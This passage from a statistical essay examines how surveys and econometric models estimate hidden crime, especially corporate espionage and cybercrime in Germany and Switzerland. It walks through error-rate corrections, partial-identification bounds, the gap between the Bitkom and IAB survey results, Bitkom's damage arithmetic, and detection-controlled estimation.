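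Embarrassment seems to have a similar effect on fraud victims. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) reports that in the few studies that interviewed known victims, only about half admitted they had been defrauded. Haverkamp describes a study of violent couples in which the victims reported fewer and less serious assaults than the offenders did. But researchers in Freiburg who compared pupils' accounts of their own offences and police contacts with police records found that the pupils had answered correctly.

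None of these checks can measure the awareness rate. The share of crimes that a survey picks up is the product of two rates:

share picked up = awareness rate × share of known crimes that victims mention

The San Jose researchers took their victims from police files, so practically everyone in the sample knew about the crime. The test therefore measured only how often victims told interviewers about a crime they had noticed. A reverse record check of companies that had reported espionage to the police would have the same limitation.

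### People who did not know

Testing whether victims notice a crime requires a list of victims compiled without their help. One exists for stolen passwords. Troy Hunt, a security expert, collects stolen account details that turn up online and adds them to Have I Been Pwned, a database searchable by email address, whether or not the account owners noticed the theft. In August 2022 the database covered 622 breached websites and over 11 billion accounts.

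Mayer, Zou and colleagues used the database to show people breaches that had exposed their details, and asked whether they had known about them. Participants were unaware of 74% of the breaches, a result cited in *Echoes in the Digital Abyss* (2026).

Zou, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, used the same approach in the United States in the summer of 2022. They looked up each participant's email address, randomly picked one breach that had exposed a password, and described it to the participant. Of 1,386 people, 7.0% already knew the breach had affected them, 82.3% did not and 10.8% were unsure. About three quarters had heard of the breached company.

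The 7% is somewhat too low as a measure of awareness. The study was mainly about persuading people to change their passwords, so Zou and colleagues dropped 266 participants who said they had already done so and who were more likely to have known. If all 266 had known, the share would rise to about 22%, close to the 26% implied by the earlier study. The breaches were also five years old on average, and nearly half the participants thought they had no account with the company or weren't sure. Some of them may have received a warning years ago and forgotten it, in which case they would answer "no" just like people who never knew.

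More than half of the participants (57%) knew that some other breach had exposed them. Many would therefore have answered correctly if a survey had asked whether a breach had ever affected them, but they would have missed most breaches if asked to list them all. This suggests that surveys about espionage may estimate the number of firms that spies have targeted more accurately than the number of intrusions.

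Applying these percentages to companies would be a mistake. Firms have security staff, so they should be more aware of breaches than someone with a forgotten gaming account. But the database contains only breaches whose data later surfaced, and an intelligence service that steals research files has strong reason to keep them to itself. These two differences work in opposite directions, and the password studies can't show which matters more.

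Browsing records offer a check on awareness that does not rely on memory. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2021), in *What breach?*, found that only 16% of participants had visited a web page about any of six widely publicized security incidents, and that few had read about an incident even when it had probably affected them. People can also hear about a breach from television or a letter, so awareness may be higher than 16%.

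Some victims notice an incident without recognizing it as a crime. Carr, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting*, first asked 204 Canadians whether they had been victims of cybercrime, and half said yes. When the researchers then gave specific examples, 91% said they had experienced at least one. The researchers had no outside record to check these answers against, and some of the incidents may have been trivial, but the gap is large and better questions can narrow it. Researchers surveying firms could ask about logins at odd hours or unexplained outgoing traffic before mentioning espionage, though such examples help only respondents who noticed something.

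*The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of research on Australian small businesses, mentions detection software installed on users' machines as one way to count attacks that owners never notice. This count doesn't depend on the owner's awareness, but it includes only threats that the software can recognize.

Companies that run accounts for others can study intrusions without relying on victims to report them. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) used records of Microsoft business accounts, because people who discover an intrusion may just change the password and tell nobody. Specialists had manually reviewed a set of suspicious accounts and counted how many were compromised. To estimate the total, the researchers used a benchmark multiplier, which works like the survey-based multiplier for burglary but divides the number of cases on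 a well-checked list by the estimated share of all cases that reach the list. They could estimate that share because they could draw a random sample from all the accounts. No single company or agency has a comparable view of every technology firm's network.

### Correcting for wrong answers

If researchers do know how often a survey gets wrong answers, they can correct its result. Medical statisticians do the same for imperfect tests, and two of their terms are useful here. Sensitivity is the share of true victims who answer "yes". Specificity is the share of non-victims who answer "no". Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, gives the standard formula:

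true prevalence = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

It follows from counting everyone who says "yes". They are either victims who answer correctly or non-victims who answer wrongly. If p is the true prevalence, then

observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives the formula.

Suppose 9% of firms in a survey say a foreign state has spied on them, and that only 20% of the firms that were spied on say so. If specificity is 98%, the true prevalence is 0.07 / 0.18, or 39%. If specificity is 92%, the true prevalence is 0.01 / 0.12, or 8%.

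The estimates differ because the same 90 "yes" answers from 1,000 firms can include few or many mistakes, depending on the specificity. At a specificity of 98%, about 389 firms were spied on and 78 of them say so, while 12 of the other 611 wrongly think they were. At 92%, only about 83 firms were spied on and 17 of them say so, and the other 73 "yes" answers are mistakes.

Mistaken "yes" answers matter just as much in this calculation as victims who stay silent, though most discussion of hidden crime concerns the silent victims. A firm could easily mistake an ordinary criminal for a spy, or assume that a rival with a similar product must have stolen the design. When most firms are not victims, a small error rate among them produces many false cases. The table shows the true prevalence that the same 9% implies under different assumptions.

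| Sensitivity | Specificity 100% | Specificity 98% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 88% | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 45% | 39% | 27% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |

If the survey's sensitivity is 90%, roughly what was found for burglary in San Jose, the true share of firms victimized is between 1% and 10%, and a critic could object only that the survey's estimate might be too high. If sensitivity is 10% or 20%, the same survey result could mean either that espionage is fairly rare or that most firms are victims.

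The correction also magnifies sampling error because it divides by a small number. In a random sample of 2,000 firms, the observed 9% would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.18 raises the margin to about 7 points, even if sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. Sensitivity is also an average over clumsy and skilled intruders, so it would shift whenever the mix changed.

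### Bounds instead of a single figure

Researchers who don't know the error rates can assume a range for them and calculate a lower and an upper bound on the answer. Every value between the bounds is consistent with the data and the assumptions. Econometricians call this partial identification.

Stoye developed such bounds for COVID-19 early in the pandemic, when only a small and unrepresentative part of the population had taken a test. The same reasoning applies to a survey that many firms refuse to answer. Let 40% of firms respond, with 9% of them reporting espionage, and assume for simplicity that no firm reports it wrongly. The reported cases are 0.40 × 0.09, or 3.6% of all firms. If every answer is correct, the true prevalence is at least 3.6%, and at most 63.6% in case all the firms that refused were victims. Now let sensitivity lie anywhere between 10% and 50%:

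lower bound = 0.036 / 0.50 = 7%

upper bound = 0.036 / 0.10 + 0.60 = 96%

Further assumptions can narrow the range. Stoye assumed that people who took a test were at least as likely to be infected as people who did not, which was plausible when doctors mainly tested the sick. The equivalent assumption here would be that firms that respond are at least as likely to be victims as those that refuse. That would lower the upper bound only to 90%, and it may be false, because a firm with something to hide has a reason to refuse.

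The method gave useful answers for COVID-19 because prior research had examined how well the tests worked. Stoye took test sensitivity to be between 70% and 95%, a range this research supported, and the resulting bounds put Italy's infection fatality rate well above that of influenza by mid-April 2020. No such research supports the range of 10% to 50% for espionage.

Fé's *Partial Identification of the Dark Figure of Crime* (2024) used the Crime Survey for England and Wales to put bounds on the dark figure, expressed as a proportion. The bounds were 0 and 0.774 under the weakest assumptions, and 0.351 and 0.411 under the strongest. Fé preferred a range of 0.31 to 0.51, which allows for 25% reporting error but assumes that nobody claims a crime that did not happen. Fé concluded that raw survey estimates remain valuable when misreporting is 10% or less, and recommended wider bounds for infrequent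 crimes that carry stigma, such as sexual offences.

Espionage is probably well outside the range in which Fé's method works. In the example where 39% of firms are victims, 80% of victims answer wrongly, and these firms make up 31% of all firms. Both figures exceed the 25% error that Fé allowed for. Fé's assumption that nobody over-reports is also harder to defend for espionage than for burglary, because it is difficult for a firm to know who was behind an intrusion.

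*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024), an econometrics paper, shows that a known limit on the rate of wrong answers narrows the bounds, and that a lower limit narrows them further. It mentions previous studies, administrative data and theoretical models as possible sources for that limit. Theory alone reveals little about how many spies a firm fails to notice, and previous studies or records help only if someone identified the victims without asking them. Researchers can therefore correct a survey of espionage only where they have an independent list of true victims, such as the attackers' own records.

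Ideally, the list would include every victim or a random sample of them. A real list will have gaps and errors, which make the survey's sensitivity uncertain. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) addresses the same problem in medicine, where doctors judge a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can then only be bounded. But the false-negative and false-positive rates constrain each other, so analyzing them together gives narrower bounds than treating them separately.

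Researchers also cannot measure specificity with a list of victims. They would need firms that they knew no state had spied on, and it is hard to see who could certify one. Even if they used a list to establish that sensitivity was exactly 20%, the survey result of 9% would imply a true prevalence between 8% (if specificity was 92%) and 45% (if it was 100%).

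## Asking companies about computer crime and spying, 1970s to today

Most public figures on spying against companies come from surveys of the companies themselves. The results vary far more than those of burglary surveys. In one German survey, 8.9% of establishments reported a confirmed espionage attack within the past five years. In another, 81% of firms reported theft, espionage or sabotage within the past twelve months. Part of the difference comes from what each survey counted and whom it asked, but some of it is hard to explain.

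### From burglary to computer viruses

The first national surveys of American businesses asked about ordinary crime. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Commercial Victimization Surveys, 1973-1977* (2006), interviewers collected details of burglaries and robberies from all types of commercial establishments, and from political, cultural and religious organizations. Shopkeepers notice both crimes, so the awareness rate was hardly a concern. The main difficulty was finding enough cases to analyse. Interviewers had to visit a great many establishments because few suffer either crime in a given year.

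Computer crime is easier to miss. In 2005 the longest-running survey of it was the annual one by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI. CSI/FBI (2005) relied on answers from 700 computer security practitioners in companies, government agencies, banks, hospitals and universities. Organizations that employ such practitioners are probably better than average at noticing intrusions, and may also be more attractive targets, so the answers are a poor guide to businesses in general.

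The Bureau of Justice Statistics ran a much larger survey for the same year, the National Computer Security Survey, which covered 36 industries. *Cybercrime against Businesses, 2005* (Rantala 2008) reports that 67% of the 7,818 businesses that responded had detected at least one cybercrime. Nearly 60% had detected an attack, 11% a theft and 24% some other incident. Viruses were the most common type of attack, detected by 52% of businesses, according to the Bureau's announcement, *67 Percent of Responding Businesses Detected Cybercrime in 2005*. These percentages describe the firms that answered, not all 7.3 million American businesses.

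The same survey gives a very different picture if one counts incidents instead of firms. Respondents detected more than 22 million incidents, or about 2,800 per business. About 20 million of these were in the "other" group, mainly spyware, adware, phishing and spoofing. Thefts would hardly affect this total, which could change by more than the number of all thefts if a few large firms counted phishing messages differently.

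Reporting rates depended just as much on the offence. According to SecurityFocus' *Two-thirds of firms hit by cybercrime* (2008), more than half of the companies that suffered a theft reported one to law enforcement, but companies reported only 6% of attacks. A survey-based multiplier would therefore be about 17 for attacks and less than 2 for thefts. *FBI survey finds cybercrime rising* (2006) describes an FBI survey of 2,000 organizations in four states around 2005. Nearly nine in ten had experienced an incident, and 9% of those attacked had told law enforcement. Many of the others believed that the attack was not illegal or that the police could do little about it. The two surveys covered the same country and year, but the share of organizations hit differed by some 20 percentage points between them.

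The Bureau ran its survey only once, so the results cannot show a trend. The British government runs a survey every year, the Cyber Security Breaches Survey. In the 2025 edition, 43% of businesses said they had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, most often phishing. The government warns that the survey measures only breaches that organizations have identified, and that the true figure may be higher.

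### Surveys that ask about spying

Germany has produced more surveys of spying than most countries. *Wirtschaftsspionage und Konkurrenzausspähung* (Wallwaey, Bollhöfer and Knickmeier, 2019) lists 18 German studies of economic crime and spying from 2010 to 2018. Consultancies and trade associations produced nearly all of them, and some of these organizations, or their members, sell protection against the threat they measure. German law doesn't define either economic or industrial espionage, so researchers have had to choose their own wording for each study.

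The book came out of WISKOS, a research project on spying funded by the German research ministry. Its survey of manufacturers used a 2015 mailing to 15,720 plants, and 1,282 (8%) returned a usable questionnaire. Bollhöfer and Jäger found that 11% of plants had a known case or a concrete suspicion within the past five years. The share was 18% among plants with 250 or more employees and 21% in the electronics industry. They call the 11% a minimum and suspect that the double dark field, meaning cases the firm never noticed, is many times larger. That may well be true, but their survey gives no evidence of how many times larger. The 11% is also not strictly a minimum, because it includes suspicions, some of which may be wrong.

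Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service commissioned a similar study from the University of Bern. For *Wirtschaftsspionage in der Schweiz*, Zwahlen, Marti and colleagues (2020) started with a random sample of 3,065 firms in industries that the service had selected. Staff telephoned the firms to find the right contact and encourage participation, and 362 (12%) completed the online questionnaire.

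The summary of the Bern study overstates the result when it says that 15% of firms had experienced economic espionage. Of the 426 people who answered the question, including some who did not complete the questionnaire, 30 (7%) reported one or more cases and another 34 only suspected one. The 15% combines both groups. The question also had no time limit, so a case from the 1990s would count.

The Bern team also interviewed 43 firms for an hour or more each, and 13 of them (30%) said they had been victims at least once. The summary presents this as a third of companies, but the sample is too small and self-selected to support that generalization. Of the 43 firms, 41 had come forward after the intelligence service sent out information about the study, and firms that had been victims were presumably more likely to volunteer. Even if the 43 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval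 would run from about 19% to 45%. The long interviews may also have helped people remember or recognize cases, but the study can't separate that effect from self-selection.

The largest survey is the Establishment Panel of the IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. It covers around 15,000 establishments of all sizes each year. In 2023, about 70% of previous participants responded, as did about 11% of establishments approached for the first time. Glitz, Kohaut and Möller (2025), in *Nine percent of businesses fall victim to espionage*, report that 8.9% of establishments had a confirmed attack in the past five years and 7.3% had a suspected one. Some had both, so 12.0% had at least one of the two.

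The IAB questionnaire listed five types of incident, with separate boxes for suspected and confirmed attacks. Most of the confirmed attacks were hacker attacks on IT systems, which 5.5% of all establishments reported. Digital theft of sensitive data was reported by 1.9%, theft of physical documents, samples or machines by 1.7%, and eavesdropping by 0.8%. Glitz and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have counted ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, as a hacker attack. If so, a good part of the 8.9% is extortion rather than espionage.

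Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, gets by far the highest figures. It asks firms whether they have been affected by "theft, industrial espionage or sabotage" in the past twelve months. Bitkom's *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026) reports that 67% of firms said yes and another 29% suspected it.

| Survey | Firms covered | Period | Confirmed | Confirmed or suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
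| Bollhöfer and Jäger, 2015 data | German manufacturing plants | 5 years | not separated | 11% |
| Zwahlen and colleagues, 2020 | Swiss firms in selected industries, 5 or more employees | no limit | 7% | 15% |
| Glitz and colleagues, 2023 data | German establishments of all sizes | 5 years | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Bitkom, 2024 | German firms, 10 or more employees | 12 months | 81% | 91% |
| Bitkom, 2026 | German firms, 10 or more employees | 12 months | 67% | 96% |

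### Why Bitkom and the IAB disagree

The different periods widen the gap between the surveys' results. The IAB's 8.9% over five years would be about 1.8% a year if different establishments were attacked each year, or 8.9% a year if the same ones were attacked every year. Bitkom's 81% for 2024 is 9 to 45 times as high as these yearly rates.

Glitz and colleagues offer two explanations, that Bitkom asks about more offences and that it leaves out small firms. Their results show that leaving out small firms can explain only a little. The confirmed rate rises with size, from 7.3% of establishments with fewer than 10 employees to 10.9% of those with 10 to 49 and 19.9% of those with 200 or more. Removing the smallest establishments would therefore raise the overall rate to between 10.9% and 19.9%, probably near the bottom of that range because most of the remaining establishments are small too.

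The choice of offences matters much more. Bitkom includes the theft of laptops and phones, which 60% of firms reported or suspected in 2026, more than any other offence. Digital sabotage came next, at 57%. Device theft was also the most common offence in the 2017 survey, when Bitkom noted that it was usually unclear whether thieves wanted the device or the data on it. A firm that had a laptop stolen on a train counts the same as a firm that lost its designs to a foreign intelligence service.

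Other surveys also suggest that broader wording produces higher figures. A survey by the German communications research institute WIK (2018) asked small and medium-sized firms about a list of IT security problems, and about 5% said someone had spied on the company. Glitz and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy Corporate Trust in which 29.1% of firms reported espionage "or other forms of information leakage" within three years. *Cyberangriffe gegen Unternehmen in Deutschland* (Dreißigacker, von Skarczinski and Wollinger, 2020) mentions studies from 2015 and 2016 in which 40% to 50% of firms had suffered espionage, sabotage or data theft within two years. Besides WISKOS's figure of 11% for manufacturing plants, Zwahlen and colleagues cite a WISKOS finding that one in three small and medium-sized German firms had been a victim. Bollhöfer and Jäger attribute the wide range of German results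 to differences in wording and in what people associate with the words.

But the list of offences can't be the whole explanation either, because the gap remains even for a single offence. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 30% of firms were certain that they had suffered digital theft of business data in the past twelve months. In the IAB survey, 1.9% reported digital theft of sensitive data over five years. If all the establishments in the IAB survey had 200 or more employees, and data theft rose with size as fast as attacks in general, the 1.9% would become about 4%. That is still only about a seventh of Bitkom's figure, even though the IAB survey covers a period five times as long.

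Some of the remaining gap may be real. The surveys are three years apart, and "business data" is broader than "sensitive data". Ransomware gangs often steal files before they lock them, and 45% of firms in the 2026 survey said they had faced a ransomware attack within the year. A manager whose customer list was copied this way could reasonably report data theft to Bitkom, but might not think of it when the IAB asks about espionage.

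Victims may also be more willing than other firms to take part in a survey about attacks. Bitkom's description of its method gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points but no response rate, so outsiders can't judge how much this affected the result. To explain the gap alone, victims would have to be about 22 times as likely as other firms to take part. Suppose 190 of 10,000 firms have suffered data theft, as in the IAB's results. Even if all 190 answered the survey, they would make up 30% of respondents only if no more than about 440 of the other 9,810 firms answered.

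Another possible reason is that different people answer the two surveys. Bitkom's interviewers telephone the executives responsible for security, most of them in IT, and spend the whole interview on attacks. The IAB panel is a general survey of employers with only two questions on espionage, and the person who fills it in may deal mainly with staff and budgets. That person could easily not know about an incident that the IT department handled in an afternoon. An IT executive would be more likely to remember it, but also sees attempted break-ins every day and may count some that achieved nothing.

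The IAB survey seems the better starting point for estimating espionage because it is much larger, covers firms of all sizes, and separates data theft from other attacks. It still can't give a total, though. Its 8.9% is almost the same as the 9% in the earlier example, where the true share could be anywhere between 8% and 45% even though the sensitivity was known to be 20%.

Bitkom's survey has the opposite limitation. When 96% of firms say they are certain or suspected victims, at most 4% could be victims without suspecting anything. Unnoticed intrusions surely remain, but they mostly happen to firms that have already said yes because of a stolen phone or a virus. The share of affected firms has been between 79% and 100% in every survey since 2017, so it could not rise much even if spying increased.

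The 2026 survey also shows how loosely firms distinguish certainty from suspicion. The share of firms certain they had been victims fell from 87% to 67% in a year, while the share that only suspected it rose from 10% to 29%. The combined share hardly changed, from 97% to 96%. Bitkom describes the suspected cases as a growing dark field, but it is equally plausible that firms had much the same experiences as before and were less confident about what had happened. Among firms damaged by cyberattacks, 59% named poor detection of incidents as a reason for the attackers' success, more than named any other factor.

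### Official information and foreign intelligence

Among companies that told Bitkom they were certain they were victims, the share blaming foreign intelligence services was 8% in 2022, 7% in 2023, 20% in 2024, 28% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. If the companies are right, foreign services attacked more than five times as large a share of these victims in 2026 as in 2023.

Firms were also learning more from the authorities. Of the firms that knew something about who attacked them or from where, 24% had information from authorities in 2024, 35% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. A firm that sees only an unfamiliar login in its records can rarely tell a spy from a thief. If an intelligence agency tells the firm that a foreign service uses the server the login came from, the firm can attribute the attack to that service.

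A simple calculation shows how much of the rise this could explain. Let a be the share of firms with official information, p the share of those firms that blame a foreign service, and q the share of the other firms that do. Then

share blaming a foreign service = a × p + (1 − a) × q

Suppose p was 70% and q was 4% in all three years. The formula then gives 20% for 2024, 27% for 2025 and 37% for 2026, almost exactly what Bitkom found. The entire rise could therefore have come from more firms hearing from the authorities, with firms that had the same information no more likely to blame a foreign service in 2026 than in 2024.

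However, this requires a very large difference between the two groups. Official information became more common by 26 percentage points and attribution by 17, so p would have to exceed q by about 65 points. Official information would explain about 10 of the 17 points if the difference were 40 points, and about 5 if it were 20. Separate attribution figures for firms with and without official information would narrow this down considerably, but Bitkom doesn't publish them.

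Even with those figures, cause and effect would be unclear. Authorities presumably contact firms more often when they see more state attacks, so both shares could rise because foreign services had become more active. The largest proportional jump, from 7% to 20%, also came between 2023 and 2024, before the period for which Bitkom shows where firms got their information. Firms also used other methods to identify attackers more often. The share that relied on characteristic patterns in the attack technique rose from 9% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, and the share that used an external investigation rose from 12% to 20%.

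Firms may also be blaming different culprits for similar incidents from one year to the next. Between 2025 and 2026, the share that blamed a competitor fell from 22% to 9%, while the share that blamed a foreign service rose by 9 points. It seems unlikely that competitors cut back their spying that much in a year. Some categories also overlap. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, points out that intelligence services in many countries work through criminal groups, so a firm could correctly blame either one.

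In the Bern study, by comparison, hardly any firms had discovered a case through a tip from a state agency, and only about 1% of those that answered the question about perpetrators named a foreign government. Far more blamed former employees (25%) or current ones (17%), and 38% did not know who was responsible. These results fit the explanation that official information drives attribution, but they don't prove it, because the study covers another country and an earlier period and asked different questions. Without outside help, firms mostly seem to identify the culprits they can see for themselves, often their own staff.

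I can't say with confidence what share of the rise each cause explains, but official information probably accounts for a substantial part of it.

### How Bitkom gets its damage range

Bitkom estimates that theft, espionage and sabotage cost German companies between €211 billion and €270.8 billion in 2026. The lower figure counts only firms that were certain of an incident. According to Bitkom, the upper one assumes that 10% of firms are suspected victims. This is a confusing description, since 29% of firms suspected an incident, but the arithmetic suggests what it means:

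211 × (67 + 19) / 67 = 270.8

The 19 points are the difference between the 29% of firms that suspected they were victims in 2026 and the average of 10% from 2021 to 2025. Bitkom appears to have assumed that 10% was still the normal level of suspicion and that the other 19% of firms were definite victims. It then gave those firms the same average damage as the 67% that were sure.

The upper figure is therefore one scenario, not a maximum. Counting all the firms in the 29 points as certain victims would give €302 billion. If the firms in the extra 19 points had suffered half the average damage, the result would be €241 billion. Neither end of the range allows for sampling error or includes losses at firms that noticed nothing.

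The average damage seems too high for firms that aren't sure anything happened. About €85 billion of the €211 billion came from failed or damaged systems, lawsuits, fraud and blackmail, which are hard to overlook. Only €18.2 billion came from lost competitive advantage, which a firm could suffer without knowing why.

The shift from certainty to suspicion also explains most of the apparent €78 billion fall in damage. In 2025, 87% of firms said they were certain they had been victims, and damage totalled €289.2 billion. At the same average damage per victim, a 67% share would have produced about €223 billion, a fall of roughly €66 billion.

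### A few very large answers

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research raised a more basic objection to such totals in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). A few victims suffer most of the losses from cybercrime, so even a sample that represents the population well may misrepresent the losses. Researchers usually can't verify the losses that respondents report, and they multiply each one by the number of people or firms the respondent represents. In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

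The title refers to surveys in which men report more female sexual partners than women report male ones. In a closed population the averages should match, and a few men with very high answers can account for much of the difference. Errors in reported losses also skew upward, because someone who lost nothing can claim a large loss, but nobody can report a loss below zero to balance it.

The damage figures from Bern show how concentrated losses can be. Of the 54 firms that answered, 14 had found no damage and 13 could not put a number on it. Another 13 had lost up to 10,000 Swiss francs, nine had lost between 10,001 and 1 million, and five had each lost more than 1 million. Even if those five lost barely 1 million each, and every other firm that gave a figure lost the most its answer allowed, the five would account for over a third of the total. If one of them had instead lost 50 million, that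 firm alone would account for more than three-quarters. An estimate for all of Switzerland would then depend mainly on whether that firm was in the sample and whether its answer was right.

The problem affects surveys of companies at least as much as surveys of individuals. If Bitkom's 1,003 firms represented 300,000, each would stand for about 300, and one firm's claim of a €50 million loss would add €15 billion to the total. Between 2025 and 2026, Bitkom's figure for losses from patent infringement fell from €16.0 billion to €0.9 billion, while its figure for money lost to fraud rose from €0.9 billion to €8.4 billion. Real changes could explain this, but so could a handful of large answers, and Bitkom doesn't publish the distribution of answers needed to tell which.

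Survey designers can limit the effect of extreme answers in several ways. They can include all the largest firms in the sample, so that a very large loss at one of them counts once instead of 300 times. They can call back firms that gave extreme answers and ask for evidence. They can ask for a range instead of an exact amount, as the Bern team did, which prevents one number from dominating, although the top range still has no upper limit. They can also publish the median loss, or cap the highest answers before averaging.

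Capping makes the estimate more stable but may make it too low. If a few victims really do suffer much of the total loss, capping their answers will underestimate that total. The median describes the typical victim's loss well, but multiplying it by the number of victims doesn't give the total. Better sampling and verification are therefore better solutions than statistical trimming, though they cost more and depend on firms being willing to let researchers check their records.

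Larger samples also help, but one very large false claim can still distort the results. In the American survey of 2005, 3,247 businesses lost a total of $867 million, or about $267,000 each on average, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Cybercrime against Businesses 2005*. One false claim of $1 million would have raised that average by only about $300. But if $500 million of the total had come from one false claim, that claim would have more than doubled the total.

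Losses from espionage are hard to verify even when the firm cooperates fully. Accountants can check what a firm spent on lawyers or new computers, but the value of a stolen design depends on what the thief does with it and what the firm would otherwise have sold, possibly over many years. Zwahlen and colleagues consider national damage totals unreliable for practical and methodological reasons, and cite an earlier Bitkom study as an example. Governments have still used such surveys, as Australia's did in its national estimate.

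The objection matters much less for the share of firms affected, because each firm counts only as a yes or a no. One mistaken answer among 1,003 changes that share by about a tenth of a percentage point, however large a loss the firm reports. A survey can therefore give a usable estimate of how many firms noticed spying even when its estimate of their losses in euros is useless.

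## Models that separate offending from detection, 1989 to today

Interviewers can learn little about some offences by asking the victims. A treasury doesn't know that a company has evaded tax until an auditor finds out, the customers of a price-fixing cartel pay a little more without knowing why, and a breach of safety rules at a power station may harm nobody. Drug sales pose a similar problem because the buyer and seller both want the deal, so neither complains. Ferwerda's *Are Dark Number Estimates of Crime Feasible and Useful?* discusses both kinds of crime and notes that academics are sceptical about estimates of their total number.

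Economists who studied such offences had only the cases that inspectors, auditors and prosecutors had found. From the late 1980s, some tried to learn more from these records by modelling the offence and its discovery separately. The approach is attractive for espionage because it does not rely on victims' answers, so in principle it could count unnoticed cases, which no survey can do.

### Inspections at nuclear power stations

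Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used records of more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When an inspector reported no violation, either the plant had complied or the inspector had missed something. Feinstein modelled how often violations occurred, and extended the model to allow for violations that inspectors missed and for those that persisted from one inspection to the next. Feinstein could then rank plants by how prone they were to break the rules instead of by how often they were caught, and study how detection rates varied.

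Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, gave the method its name. It has one equation for the probability that a company commits a violation and another for the probability that an investigator detects a violation that exists. Researchers observe only the product of the two:

Pr(recorded violation) = Pr(violation) × Pr(detection, given a violation)

The first equation contains characteristics of the company, and the second can also contain characteristics of the investigator. Feinstein acknowledged that it is not obvious whether a single observed number can be split into two in only one way. A made-up example shows how far the split can go. Suppose a careful inspector and a hurried one each visit many old and new plants, chance decides who goes where, and they report violations in these shares of their visits:

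| | Careful inspector | Hurried inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Old plants | 24% | 12% |
| New plants | 12% | 6% |

The careful inspector reports twice as many violations at both kinds of plant. Because the two inspectors were assigned at random to similar plants, the careful one must detect twice the share of violations. By the same reasoning, old plants must break the rules twice as often as new ones. Plant age and the choice of inspector are instruments, measured factors that each change either offending or detection but not both. The reasoning fails if violations are easier to spot at old plants, or if plants behave better when they expect the careful inspector.

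Even with perfect instruments, these figures give only ratios. They fit equally well whether old plants break the rules 30% of the time and the careful inspector catches 80% of violations, or old plants break the rules 60% of the time and the careful inspector catches 40%. But old plants must break the rules at least 24% of the time, because the careful inspector found violations at that rate.

To get an actual rate, researchers need a further assumption, such as that detection is almost complete for one category of crime. According to Bellert and colleagues, the economist Steven Levitt assumed in 1998 that police record nearly all murders, and used murder as a reference point for estimating the unrecorded share of other crimes.

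Feinstein's two equations were probits, which make such an assumption less visibly. A probit adds up the factors that affect an outcome into a score, then uses the bell curve to convert the score into a probability. Raising the score from −3 to −2 raises the probability from 0.13% to 2.3%, or about 17 times. Raising it from −1 to 0 raises the probability from 16% to 50%, or about three times. The same step therefore has a smaller proportional effect when the event is common. The model fits a high rate of violation if the first step in an instrument doubles recorded violations and the second raises them much less, and a low rate if each step doubles them. The estimated rate then depends on the curve, and there is no particular reason why safety violations, or spying, should follow it.

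Detection controlled estimation also needs a list of everyone who was investigated, including those found innocent. Nuclear regulators and tax authorities have such lists, and Feinstein applied the method to tax evasion in 1991. Nobody has a similar list of technology firms whose networks an expert has searched for spies.

### Cartels that came to light

Researchers who study cartels usually have no list of investigations either, but they often know when each discovered cartel began and ended. Peter Bryant and Edwin Eckard used these dates in 1991 to study price-fixing cases that the US Department of Justice had prosecuted. If a cartel's chance of ending is the same every year, that annual chance equals 1 divided by the average duration. An average of six years implies about 17% a year, and just under eight years implies 13%. Bellert and colleagues report that Bryant and Eckard put the probability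 of detection at 13% to 17% a year for American cartels discovered between 1961 and 1988. A later study of European cartels from 1969 to 2007 found 12.9% to 13.3%.

The estimated detection rate of about one cartel in seven each year applies only to cartels that the authorities eventually caught. Suppose 100 careless cartels each run a 15% risk of discovery a year, and 400 careful ones run no risk. Every cartel in the prosecutors' files would come from the careless group, so an estimate based on how long those cartels lasted would be 15%, while the average risk for all 500 is 3%.

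Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2023), in *Simulating collusion*, tested this problem by simulating cartels under three standard economic models, so they knew about the undetected cartels too. Methods based on duration gave a good estimate of the risk of being caught for the detected cartels, but the estimate was far from the true risk for all cartels. IBM's average of 207 days to discover a cyberattack has the same limitation, because it includes only attacks that were discovered.

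Another method, borrowed from biologists who count wild animals, compares overlapping lists. If police know of 100 attacks, a security company knows of 50, and 20 are on both lists, the police seem to know about 40% of attacks (20 of the 50), which implies a total of 250. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) linked 434 Dutch police reports from 2019 to 2022 with 69 cases from a company that helps victims recover and 61 from sites where gangs publish stolen data. It estimated 138 attacks on large companies and 219 on medium-sized ones, about 40% of which were on at least one list. The researchers judged their estimate for small companies unreliable. Allowing for a direct link between the police and leak-site lists also roughly doubled the estimated number of unseen attacks on the larger companies. The method misses victims who have no chance of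 being on any list. Ransomware victims have some chance, if only because the gang demands money from them. But a company that never notices a spy won't call the police or hire a recovery company, and a spy who wants research for a foreign state has little reason to publish it. Unless an outsider discovers the intrusion, the company will be missing from every list, however many lists of this kind are added. Bellert and colleagues found that this method, too, failed to recover the true risk for all their simulated cartels.

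### Two equations for Swiss cybercrime

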